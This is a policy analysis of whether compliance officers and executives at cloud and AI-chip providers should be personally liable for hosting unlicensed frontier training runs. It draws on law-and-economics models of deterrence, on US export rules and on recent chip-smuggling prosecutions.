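# Personal liability of compliance officers and executives at compute providers

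## What would a compute provider have to check, and who inside it decides?

A compute provider is a company that gives others access to large-scale computing power. It may be a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, or a smaller firm that rents out AI chips. Under proposals to license the most powerful AI systems, a developer would need a training licence before beginning a large enough training run, and the provider would have to refuse any developer without one. If the provider hosted the run anyway, a government could fine the company, a cost that would fall first on its owners (firm liability), penalise named people who work there (personal liability), or do both. No international training licence is currently in force, and nobody has yet faced punishment for hosting a run without one.

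Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from data. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, and it is expensive because it requires so much arithmetic. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) puts the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 55 million, and cites an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers spread this work over tens of thousands of specialised chips, connected so they can constantly exchange results. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that many developers rent chips because the buildings, power and cooling cost a great deal up front, and a company that runs many chips can run each one more cheaply.

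Checks by compute providers appeal to regulators because few companies can host such a run, far fewer than there are banks, and because a provider can cut off access at any moment, which nobody can do to a chip already shipped abroad. However, some of the largest developers own their data centres or have an exclusive partner. Heim and colleagues count this internal supply as compute provision too, so that a company could not escape the rules by declining to call itself a customer. In such a company, the person who checks the licence and the person who wants the run may well report to the same chief executive.

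### From knowing the customer to checking a licence

Egan and Heim model their scheme on banking, where banks must do know-your-customer checks to establish who a customer is, who controls it and whether its transactions fit its business. They propose that the US government require similar checks from compute providers, but only for customers whose computing passes a threshold. They would measure this threshold in total operations (single additions or multiplications) and revise it as training methods improve. It would start at about the level of GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023.

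A provider can estimate that total without opening a customer's files, because it bills by the chip-hour. It multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the seconds of use, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. A hypothetical order for 20,000 chips over 90 days, with each chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would come to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about 6 × 10²⁵ at 40 per cent of full speed, which is a more realistic assumption. If the law required a licence for 10²⁶ operations or more, the provider could tell from the invoice that the customer was able to reach the threshold, but not whether it did. Heim and colleagues describe a customer's total use as an upper bound on the size of any single workload. That bound covers only what the customer bought from that provider, so a developer who splits a run among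 several providers may stay under the threshold at each.

Egan and Heim suggest asking customers near the threshold for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, the identity of every beneficial owner (anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership), a general description of what the computing power is for, and details of anyone they sublet it to. The provider would compare the answers with government registries and lists of restricted companies, and record each approval and refusal. It would also monitor customers after the sale, since a customer may buy a little at a time, or rent a cluster to serve a finished model and then use that cluster to train a new one.

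They use banking to warn that companies may ignore duties that aren't backed by penalties. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty in 1985, which was imposed on the Bank of Boston rather than on an individual banker.

Know-your-customer checks do not go as far as checking a licence. Egan and Heim regard them as groundwork for later safety rules, and Heim and colleagues describe more fully what a provider could do, giving it four roles. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who used how much computing power. As a verifier, it tests whether a customer's identity and activity match what the customer has declared. As an enforcer, it acts on the result, if necessary by withholding chips until the developer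 proves that it has approval to train. Providers already guard their buildings and keep usage records for business reasons. Liability for an unlicensed run would depend mainly on verifying and enforcing, where somebody has to judge whether a paying customer is complying and then act against it if it is not.

### What a provider can see

How far anyone at a provider can fairly be held responsible depends on what the company can find out. Heim and colleagues examined this using published privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. Providers already hold names, addresses and payment details, though a customer can fake many of these. They also know which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours, which the customer can hardly falsify because the figures come from the provider's own billing. For maintenance, they measure power consumption and the traffic between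 machines, and some measure how hard each chip is working. A customer could disguise these patterns, but doing so would probably slow training. Providers design their systems so that they don't see a customer's code, training data or run settings, because customers expect confidentiality.

A provider can still infer a good deal about the type of workload from outward signs. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with characteristic patterns of communication among them and little traffic to the internet. They report that classifiers trained on a public data set from MIT, covering more than 3,000 workloads, had reached 95 per cent accuracy in telling apart ten kinds of AI model. Accuracy would probably be lower at a commercial provider, because researchers in this field mostly generated the workloads themselves,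 with more standardised software and fewer hardware configurations than a provider would meet. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Egan and Heim add that training a model and serving one to many users both consume a great deal of computing power, so the purpose of a cluster is not always clear. Heim and colleagues therefore sketch a procedure in which the customer declares what it will run, software compares the declaration with the machine measurements, and staff follow up the doubtful cases.

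Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what kind of data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. "Confidential computing", in which protected hardware lets a customer prove a fact about its workload without revealing the rest, might change this, but Heim and colleagues say it needs more development. Until then, a licence with conditions on data or testing would require the provider's staff to check things they have no way of finding out, and punishing them for missing a violation would be hard to justify.

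### The US proposal of January 2024

A rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers got as far as a draft, which the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed on 29 January 2024. The proposal relied on one executive order from President Trump's first term and one from President Biden. The text is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company would keep a written identification programme, collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and verify identity before opening an account. It would decide in advance what to do when it could not form "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was, and would keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The rule would not cover accounts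 whose customer and beneficial owners were all US persons, which is a large gap if the concern is unlicensed training rather than foreign hackers.

The draft also covered training directly. A provider would have to report any dealing with a foreign person that it knew could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The department could then block certain customers' use of cloud services or attach conditions to it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. These provisions would not have required a licence to train a model.

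As of December 2026, the proposal appears not to have become a rule, and AGORA lists it as not yet enacted. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) doesn't include it in the highlights of the department's spring 2025 agenda, but an omission from a list of highlights doesn't show that the department dropped it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that the reporting of AI training was based on.

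A different rule did take effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, US export controls did not stop a data centre from giving a customer remote access to chips that nobody could lawfully ship to that customer, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must check who owns their customers to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a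 rating of chip speed; that is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule therefore depends on who owns the customer and how powerful the rented machines are, whereas a training licence would depend on what the customer does with the machines, regardless of ownership. Individuals can already be penalised for breaches of the export rules, but not for hosting unlicensed training.

### One order, followed through the company

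The four-role scheme has the provider as a single actor, but assessing personal liability requires looking at the people inside it. The division of work described here is inferred from how large companies generally handle big contracts, and titles and powers will differ between firms.

Suppose the customer in the hypothetical order holds a genuine licence, but only for a run of up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The order comes to 43.2 million chip-hours, or $108 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. The sales team hears of it first and learns what the customer wants, by when, and often why. Salespeople may earn commission on the deal. They can decline to pursue it, or they can record its purpose as "AI development" without further detail.

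The file then goes to the staff who carry out customer checks. They know who owns the company, they see the licence, and they can ask the issuing authority whether it is genuine. They can also hold up the account. But they may lack the technical knowledge to see that 20,000 chips for 90 days is too much for the run on the licence.

Capacity planners know which chips the customer gets, in which building and with what network between them, because they make those decisions. A large cluster with very fast connections is itself a sign of training. Once the run begins, operations engineers can watch the load and the power draw. They can shut the customer out faster than anyone else in the company, but their ordinary work gives them no reason to see the licence.

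The compliance officer, the employee responsible for the company's system for obeying the rules, should see both kinds of information together, but whether that happens depends on what the system sends up. The officer's refusal is final at some companies, while at others the head of the cloud business can override it. A contract of this size would probably reach the chief executive, perhaps as a one-page summary. The chief executive can stop the order at any stage, and also decides, long before it arrives, how many people work on customer checks and whether the compliance officer's refusal stands.

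So the customer can train well beyond its licence even though nobody at the provider has lied or had all the facts. The checking team saw a valid document, and the planners saw an ordinary large order. The timing of the discovery also matters, because refusing a customer before signature only loses the provider a sale, while cutting one off two months into training may destroy work worth tens of millions of dollars and, if the suspicion was wrong, bring a lawsuit.

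### Forms of personal liability and standards of fault

A government could punish a compliance officer or executive with a fine, a ban from the role or a criminal sentence. An employer or insurer may sometimes pay the fine. A ban takes away the person's livelihood, and a regulator can often impose one without a criminal trial. A criminal sentence can mean prison and usually requires the highest standard of proof. Dismissal and a lost bonus are not personal liability in this sense, because the employer decides them.

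The fault standard, which is separate from the penalty, is what the authority must show about a person's conduct or state of mind before it can punish. The table lists the standards from easiest to hardest for the authority to meet.

| Fault standard | What the authority must show | Example at the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The unlicensed run took place and the person held the responsible post | The compliance officer is liable although the customer's forged licence would have fooled anyone |
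| Negligence | The person took less care than a competent person in the same position would have taken | An employee in customer checks never asked the issuing authority about the licence |
| Reasonable steps | A manager failed to do what could reasonably be expected to prevent the breach | The compliance officer set up no procedure for comparing licences with chip orders |
| Recklessness | The person saw a serious risk and took it without justification | The chief executive read a warning that the cluster was too large for the licence, and signed |
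| Knowledge or wilfulness | The person knew that the run was unlicensed or, for wilfulness, also meant to break the law | A sales director helped the customer to describe training as something else |

Negligence and reasonable steps are similar standards, and lawyers could argue about how to rank them. In practice, negligence can catch anyone who does a task badly, while reasonable steps is aimed at managers and the systems they run. Knowledge can include more than certainty. Gibson Dunn explain that in the 2024 US proposal it covered awareness that something was highly probable, which an authority could infer from wilful blindness. Under that definition, a sales director who deliberately avoided asking what the chips were for would be at risk.

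If liability required knowledge, no one would be liable in the case of the undersized licence, because each employee honestly held only half of the information. Under strict liability, the compliance officer would be liable whether or not any sensible procedure could have caught the mismatch. Under a reasonable-steps standard, the outcome would depend on whose job it was to compare the licence with the chip order. If the company had never given anyone that job, the authority would remain with the chief executive.

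## Why punish a person when the firm can be fined?

A large enough fine on a compute provider gives its owners a reason to keep unlicensed runs out, and they can give staff the same incentive through pay, bonuses and dismissal. Economists who study law have therefore asked what a separate penalty on an employee could add. Most of the key articles date from the 1980s and early 1990s, after industrial disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill did far more damage than any employee could have paid for. These economists had factories and tankers in mind, so their results apply to compute providers only by inference.

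### The deterrence condition

*Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026) restates a basic condition from the economist Gary Becker. A firm will refrain from misconduct when the penalty (F) multiplied by the probability of punishment (p) exceeds the gain (B), so F must be larger than B ÷ p. This assumes that the decision-maker is indifferent to risk and considers a one-in-five chance of losing $100 no worse than losing $20 for certain.

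Suppose a customer with no licence places the $108 million order described earlier. Assume that the provider would keep a quarter of the price as profit and that the authority would have a one in five chance of discovering the run. The deal would earn the salesperson a $300,000 bonus and add $1 million to the chief executive's share-linked pay. Approving the order would be worth $20,000 to the compliance officer, through a larger bonus and fewer quarrels. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

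| Who decides | Gain from hosting the run | Penalty must exceed, at 20% detection | Penalty must exceed, at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | $27 million | $135 million | $67.5 million |
| Chief executive | $1 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Salesperson | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $750,000 |
| Compliance officer | $20,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Doubling the chance of detection halves every penalty. The compliance officer, who has the least to gain, is also the cheapest to deter.

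An authority could instead base the fine on the harm. In *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) derive a fine equal to the damage divided by the probability of enforcement, so an offender punished for one violation in five would pay five times the damage for that violation. They cite Mark Cohen's research on US federal sentencing, which found that sanctions for large harms roughly equaled the harm. Sanctions of that size are too small unless the authorities punish every violation, or lost reputation and private settlements make up the difference. The harm from unlicensed training is very hard to estimate, so the gain from the violation is probably a more usable basis for the fine.

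### When it makes no difference who pays

Segerson and Tietenberg consider a manager who decides how carefully to handle an environmental risk, and a firm that decides how much to produce. Both decisions affect the damage from an accident. If the state fines only the firm, and the firm can observe the manager's care, it can write a contract that cuts the manager's pay for carelessness by the expected increase in the fine. The manager then weighs the fine as if it were a personal one.

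Now suppose the state fines only the manager. Nobody would take the job unless the salary covered the expected fine, and the salary would have to rise as the firm expanded its risky operations. The firm therefore pays for the fine through its wage bill. Whichever of them is fined, the firm and the manager choose the efficient level of care and output, so the two fines are perfect substitutes. The state could also split the fine between them, but charging each the full amount would produce too much precaution. Segerson and Tietenberg would fine the company in this case, since proceedings against a company usually cost less.

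If a compute provider met the conditions for this result, the $135 million fine would be enough, because the provider would set pay so that no salesperson gained from an unlicensed order. But the conditions are demanding. The firm must be able to see what its employees did or tie their pay to the consequences, and pay must also respond to the firm's own decisions. The fine must be at the right level, and whoever owes it must have the money. Segerson and Tietenberg believe that real environmental cases violate each of these conditions to some degree.

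### Employees with too little to lose

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give a numerical example in which an employee can cause more harm than the firm can take out of their pay. An accident would do $500,000 of harm, and its probability is 4 per cent if the employee is careless and 1 per cent if the employee takes care. Taking care is worthwhile because it costs the employee $2,000 in effort and cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000.

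The firm must pay for all of the harm, but it can punish the employee only by withholding the wage. The job is worth taking only if a careful employee ends up with at least $30,000 after accounting for the effort of being careful. To provide that, the firm would have to offer $32,323, payable only if no accident occurs. But a careless employee would collect that wage 96 per cent of the time, for an average of $31,030, and would save the effort. The employee is therefore better off being careless, even under the largest penalty the firm can impose.

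Now suppose the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, taking assets that the firm could not reach. The wage rises to $33,333, and a careless employee can expect only $28,000, so the employee takes care. The firm has to pay an extra $1,000 on average to compensate for the risk of the fine, but it is still better off because accidents become rarer and its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000. If the state also subtracts the employee's fine from what the firm owes, the cost falls to $37,000.

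Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can collect more than an employer can because the state can threaten to jail people who don't pay, which gives them a reason to borrow from friends and relatives. Logue and colleagues reject this as a return to debtors' prison. Without that threat, the state's advantage is smaller, though the state can still impose penalties other than money.

The same problem arises on a larger scale with the salesperson in the hosting example. Suppose the provider can take back the $300,000 bonus, and dismissal would cost the salesperson another $200,000 in earnings before the next job. At a one-in-five chance of discovery, the expected loss is $100,000, well below the bonus. Adding a state fine that took $400,000 of savings would raise the expected loss to only $180,000. Even with all these penalties, the chance of discovery would have to exceed one in three to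 deter the salesperson.

A cheaper remedy, however, is to reduce the gain from misconduct. A provider could remove most of the temptation by paying no commission on a large order until somebody outside sales had confirmed the licence. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, count this kind of step among the "preventive measures" that firm liability encourages. They also point out that firm liability makes up for employees' lack of money, and that a company can often identify and discipline a guilty employee at less cost than the state. Personal liability is therefore needed only for the misconduct that remains after the firm has redesigned the job.

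### Faults the firm cannot see, or would rather not find

A firm sometimes has no basis for docking a careless employee's pay, because supervisors cannot watch every daily decision and damage may appear only after the employee has left. Segerson and Tietenberg show that if pay cannot depend on the employee's care, but employees can still demand higher pay from a riskier firm, a fine on the individual works and a fine on the firm alone does not. If pay responds to neither the employee's conduct nor the firm's decisions, the state needs both fines. Damage could well appear late in hosting too, since an unlicensed run might come to light only when the developer releases the finished model, months after the provider has paid the employee's commission.

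Fining a firm may also discourage it from looking for violations. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) describes the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's finding that monitoring deters employees but also produces evidence that an authority can use against the firm. Suppose that a provider hosts two unlicensed runs a year, each with a 20 per cent chance of discovery. At a fine of $135 million per run, the expected fines are $54 million. If an internal audit prevented one run but raised the chance of discovering the other to 60 per cent, the provider would lose money by carrying it out, because expected fines would rise to $81 million even though the number of violations had halved. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage them from monitoring for misconduct.

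Arlen and Kraakman would solve this by changing the firm's liability, without necessarily punishing an employee. In their "composite" scheme, the firm faces a high penalty, which the state reduces if the firm monitored its staff and, where required, reported what it found. A firm that did all of this would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, which gives it a reason to prevent violations as well as report them. The reduction also makes the firm's threat to investigate believable. Under simple firm liability, employees may guess that their employer would rather not investigate a past violation, because an investigation could only cost it more.

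Internal discipline works less well at the top of the company. Oliveira, Walters and Zamil (2023) note in *When the music stops*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, that board members and senior managers may be unwilling to hold their colleagues to account, and that firms fear the reputational damage of a scandal. Logue and colleagues add that prosecutors who rely on a company's own investigation tend to miss senior executives, who are well placed to steer it. At a provider, the chief executive can discipline a salesperson for an unlicensed run, but only the board can discipline the chief executive. An outside penalty therefore adds more when it falls on the executive than when it falls on the salesperson.

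### Firms too poor or too large

A fine cannot take more than a company has, a point Logue and colleagues trace to work by John Coffee in 1981 and Reinier Kraakman in 1984. Once a fine is large enough to make the company insolvent, increasing it has no further effect on the owners. If a small renter of AI chips has $50 million in assets, an expected loss of $10 million (a fifth of $50 million) will not outweigh a $27 million profit, however large a fine the statute allows. Bank failures are the extreme case, because the owners have usually lost everything before anyone could fine the bank. This is why Logue and colleagues emphasize executive liability so strongly.

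The deterrence condition doesn't depend on wealth, so even the owners of a cloud company that could easily pay $135 million should turn down a deal that loses money on average. But the executives make the decision, and the shareholders pay the fine. The largest financial institutions paid about $394 billion in fines between 2009 and 2020, according to Boston Consulting Group figures cited by Oliveira and colleagues, who observe that bankers could agree much more easily to fines that came out of other people's money. The total suggests that fining firms did not end misconduct, but it doesn't show whether the fines were too small or fell on the wrong party. A statute might also cap the fine below the level needed for deterrence.

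### Prison, and the choice of fault standard

The state can imprison people and an employer cannot, so the threat of prison can deter people whom neither dismissal nor a fine would. But imprisonment is expensive, since society pays for the prison and loses the person's work. To reduce this expense, Polinsky and Shavell would make the firm liable whenever harm occurs, but the employee liable only for negligence. If staff then took the required care and courts made no mistakes, the state would never have to imprison anyone.

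A negligence rule also induces more care when the penalty is limited. In the $500,000 accident example, a $100,000 fine under strict liability costs a careless employee $4,000 on average and a careful one $1,000, so being careful saves $3,000. Under negligence, the careful employee pays nothing and saves $4,000. Segerson and Tietenberg reach a similar result for prison. A prison term that depended only on the damage would lead to too little care unless the convicted person also suffered a large loss of reputation, but a term for falling below a set standard could produce the right amount.

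Logue and colleagues accept the case for negligence liability but doubt that prison is a credible threat to senior people. They cite a search by the scholar Todd Haugh that found only one banker prosecuted over the 2008 financial crisis. This is partly because criminal law normally requires the same person to have committed the act and had the guilty state of mind, and executives in large organisations delegate the acts. Logue and colleagues instead propose a civil penalty for executives whose negligence substantially raised the risk of a bank's collapse. It would start at five years' total pay and could rise to three times that amount for gross negligence or crime.

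They also explain that negligence works better than strict liability when the right precautions are easy to identify but the harm is hard to predict. Hosting seems to fit at least partly, because a duty to compare the licence with the chip order is easy to state, while nobody can say in advance what an unlicensed model will do. However, Logue and colleagues expect courts to judge a banker against common practice at thousands of other banks. Only a few companies can host a frontier run, so a court would have much less evidence of what a competent compliance officer does.

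### The provider as gatekeeper

In these models the employee's own conduct causes the harm. But in an unlicensed run, the customer does the training and the provider makes it possible. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to penalties on people or firms that could stop a wrong by refusing to help, though they neither commit it nor benefit most from it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are familiar examples of gatekeepers.

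The deterrence condition shows why gatekeepers are attractive targets. A developer might hope to earn billions from a frontier model, and a fine large enough to outweigh that might be impossible to collect, especially from a company abroad. In the example, the provider stands to gain $27 million and its compliance officer $20,000. A penalty too small to deter the developer could be enough to deter either of them, provided they have the power to stop the run.

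*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists known weaknesses of holding gatekeepers liable. Gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing the wrong, they depend on their clients for income, and several of them work side by side on big transactions. All three problems could arise in hosting. A compliance officer can build a file that looks good without checking much. Very few customers order tens of thousands of chips at once, so losing one could hurt a provider badly. If a developer splits its run between providers, each may assume that another has examined the licence. A developer that trains in its own data centre has no outside gatekeeper, only employees whose company wants the run to go ahead. The argument for personal liability is probably strongest there, because a penalty on the company would fall on the same owners who hope to profit from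 the model.

### The case against punishing individuals

Most people dislike risk and want to be paid for bearing it. An employee who faces a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $1 million fine would lose $10,000 on average, but may well ask for several times that in extra salary. A large company can absorb the same risk far more easily. Segerson and Tietenberg therefore prefer to fine the company when workers are risk-averse and fining either the company or the worker would have the same effect on conduct. Under strict liability, the cost could become prohibitive. Logue and colleagues expect that few qualified people would want to be bank executives without generous insurance.

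How much extra pay employees can demand depends on what the law punishes. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a firm need not compensate employees for the risk of punishment for deliberate wrongdoing that the firm does not want, because they can avoid that risk by not doing wrong. So a firm need not pay a sales director extra for the risk of being caught disguising a training run, but it must pay a compliance officer extra for the risk of being blamed in court for missing a forged licence.

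Employees who fear that a court will wrongly find them negligent may also take too much care, or avoid activities that are worthwhile for the firm and society, according to Polinsky and Shavell. A compliance officer can do this by refusing lawful customers. Kraakman's survey cites the legal scholar Bruce Chapman's view that holding the firm liable protects it from managers who over-comply to save themselves.

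It can also be difficult to find the right person to punish. With the undersized licence, each employee held only part of the information. Kraakman describes a "problem of multiple agents", in which an outsider cannot easily work out which of many employees caused the harm. Firm liability avoids this, because the company can investigate from inside or instead improve its training and screening. Personal liability may also fall on people at the wrong level of the firm. Logue and colleagues report that most individual prosecutions concern junior and middle managers, who are close enough to carry out the act and senior enough to have the required intent. At a provider, an account manager could be prosecuted while the chief executive who understaffed the checking team was not.

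Fear of punishment can also keep people quiet. Arlen's argument about audits can be extended, by inference, from firms to individuals. Suppose an operations engineer suspects that a cluster is running an undeclared training job. An email to the compliance officer would prove that both of them knew. If the law punishes only people who knew, the engineer has a reason not to send it and the officer has a reason not to ask. A negligence or reasonable-steps standard weakens that motive, because failing to ask can be an offence. But an employee who has already made a mistake could still be punished for admitting it, and so still has a reason to stay quiet.

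Arlen's proposal for corporate oversight is meant to address both dangers. As Logue and colleagues describe it, she would mainly penalize board directors, who have less to gain from misconduct than executives do. Directors would be liable only for bad faith, but they would have a duty to collect information about compliance. Logue and colleagues reply that in banks, executives make the dangerous decisions. The same seems true of a compute provider, where the board may never see an individual order. Whether personal liability makes managers more careful is an empirical question that cannot be settled with these models.

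### Who ends up paying

Someone else may end up paying an individual's fine. The company can promise to reimburse it (an indemnity) or buy directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against senior staff arising from their work. If the provider reimbursed the salesperson's $400,000 fine, the salesperson would again stand to lose only the job and the bonus. The higher salary in Polinsky and Shavell's model does not have this effect, because the employee receives it whether or not anything goes wrong and so still stands to lose the whole fine.

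Polinsky and Shavell would nevertheless allow indemnities and insurance, provided that the combined liability of the firm and the employee equals the harm. The firm would then bear the cost of any loss of care, so it would offer protection only where relieving the employee of risk was worth more than that cost. This reasoning fails if the firm is too poor to pay for the harm, or if executives arrange the protection for themselves at the shareholders' expense. Logue and colleagues would forbid insurance against their proposed penalty. Insurance need not destroy deterrence if premiums closely follow each person's conduct. But they show that premiums for US deposit insurance follow a bank's risk only roughly, and an insurer would probably find a compliance officer's care no easier to observe than a bank's risk.

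The United Kingdom takes the stricter approach in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority's rules forbid firms to pay fines that the authority imposes on their employees, and they forbid insurance against those fines. Insurance may still cover legal defence costs. Oliveira and colleagues found some constraint on using insurance to offset executives' penalties in all six banking systems they studied, including those of the UK and the United States. These rules apply to financial firms, so a training-licence law would need its own version to make the staff of compute providers pay their own fines.

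Deferred pay and clawback give the employee more to lose. With deferred pay, the company holds back part of a bonus for some years and cancels it if misconduct is discovered. With clawback, it demands the return of money already paid, which is harder to recover because the employee may have spent it. If the provider held $700,000 of the salesperson's earlier bonuses, the salesperson would stand to lose $1.6 million, including the fine, instead of $900,000. That is just over the $1.5 million that the deterrence condition requires. Deferral also suits an offence that may take years to discover.

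But an employer that profited from the run may not want to use these powers, and regulators have been slow to require it. Logue and colleagues recount that the US Congress told regulators in 2010 to restrict bankers' pay that encouraged excessive risk-taking, and that no such rule was in place fifteen years later. Many of the pay reforms proposed since then rely on publicly traded shares, which only about 14 per cent of US banks have. A privately owned company that rents out AI chips would also fall outside these reforms, unless it held back cash instead.

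## Which laws already reach individuals at cloud and data-centre companies?

An employee of a compute provider can already go to prison over what the company does with its chips, but not for hosting an unlicensed training run. US export law carries the longest sentences. Managers can also be fined or lose their jobs under European and Chinese cybersecurity law, and American company law lets shareholders sue executives who ignored a serious legal risk. The newest AI statutes mostly do not hold individuals liable.

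### What US export law can do to a person

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US controls on advanced AI chips. A person who wilfully violates it faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The same maximum penalties apply to attempts and conspiracies, and the Act forbids anyone to "permit, or approve" a prohibited export. A chief executive who approves a sale knowing that the chips will go to a prohibited destination is therefore at risk of prosecution, even if somebody else arranges the shipping.

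The Commerce Department can also impose civil penalties, generally without having to show that anyone knew about the violation. The maximum is $300,000 (which the department raises for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In theory, an individual could face a strict-liability penalty of $216 million over a $108 million sale. The department can also bar a person from exporting.

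In practice, the large civil penalties have fallen on companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security fined Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026 for shipping chipmaking equipment worth half that amount to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay the bureau $95 million and pleaded guilty, admitting that its employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university.

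All of this concerns exports, and renting out a chip is not obviously an export. On 13 May 2025 the bureau issued a policy statement on when training AI for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo might require an export licence. A licence may be necessary if the chip supplier knows that a cloud company will use the chips to train a model for such a customer, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement also covers "US persons" who support such training, which in the export rules includes individual citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. An American engineer at a data centre in Malaysia could therefore personally break the law by helping with the training, even if no chip moved.

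That is the nearest existing rule to personal liability for hosting a training run, but it is narrow. The engineer would have to know about the customer and the intended military use, and a provider normally sees neither the code nor the data. Deliberately avoiding the facts would not protect the engineer, because the export rules define knowledge as broadly as the 2024 proposal did. The warning signs that the bureau published on the same day include a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. An employee who saw such a sign and stopped asking questions would have a weak defence.

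The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies whether or not the use is military, but it puts the licensing duty on the exporter of the chips. This suggests that the data-centre manager most exposed to liability is one who misleads the exporter about who the data centre's customers are, and so helps cause an unlicensed export.

Congress has considered a more direct approach. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls their shipment, so the prison terms in export law would apply to renting out computing power without a required licence. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Liability would still depend on who was using the chips and where those users were based. An American developer that trained a model without a training licence would not be breaking export law,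 and neither would its provider.

### The chip-smuggling prosecutions

Since 2025, US prosecutors have charged a series of company owners and executives with sending AI chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest case, a March 2026 indictment that remains an allegation except where a defendant has admitted guilt. Wally Liaw co-founded the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer, sat on its board and ran business development. Prosecutors accuse Liaw, the company's Taiwan general manager Steven Chang and an outside broker, Willy Sun, of conspiring to divert servers through a company in Southeast Asia. They say that company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

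Each of the three faces one conspiracy charge under the export statute, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two further conspiracy charges that carry up to five years each. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that nobody had accused Super Micro itself of wrongdoing. The reverse happened in the Applied Materials case, where the company paid.

The indictment describes Super Micro's compliance team as a target of the deception. Prosecutors say that the defendants and the buyer's executives forged documents so that the team would approve the orders. When the team went to inspect the servers where the buyer was supposedly storing them, thousands of non-working replicas were there in place of the real machines. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) adds that the team counted 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025. The conspirators allegedly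 used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between boxes, then set up some of the same replicas for US government inspectors.

If these allegations are true, strict liability would have punished the compliance officers for being fooled by their own senior vice president. Under a reasonable-steps standard, the harder question would be whether a careful inspector would have switched a server on. A compute provider would be harder to fool this way, because it runs the chips itself and can see from its billing records that they are working. But forged papers about the customer's identity would work just as well on a provider.

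The buyer may itself be a compute provider. *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources identify the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm that presents itself as a regional cloud and supercomputing company. The indictment, which calls the firm only "Company-1", describes some of its executives as taking part in the scheme, but none of them is among the three defendants.

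Sun, the broker, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited by Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes reports that the plea agreement covers four counts and requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw, the executive, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Sun's cooperation could matter a great deal to the case against Liaw, because proving wilfulness usually requires messages or a witness who was there.

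A second group of cases involves smaller companies and the people who own or run them. In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips with falsified shipping papers. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the company faced a fine of up to twice its gain. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, chief executive of a Virginia IT services company, and Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. Both pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports.

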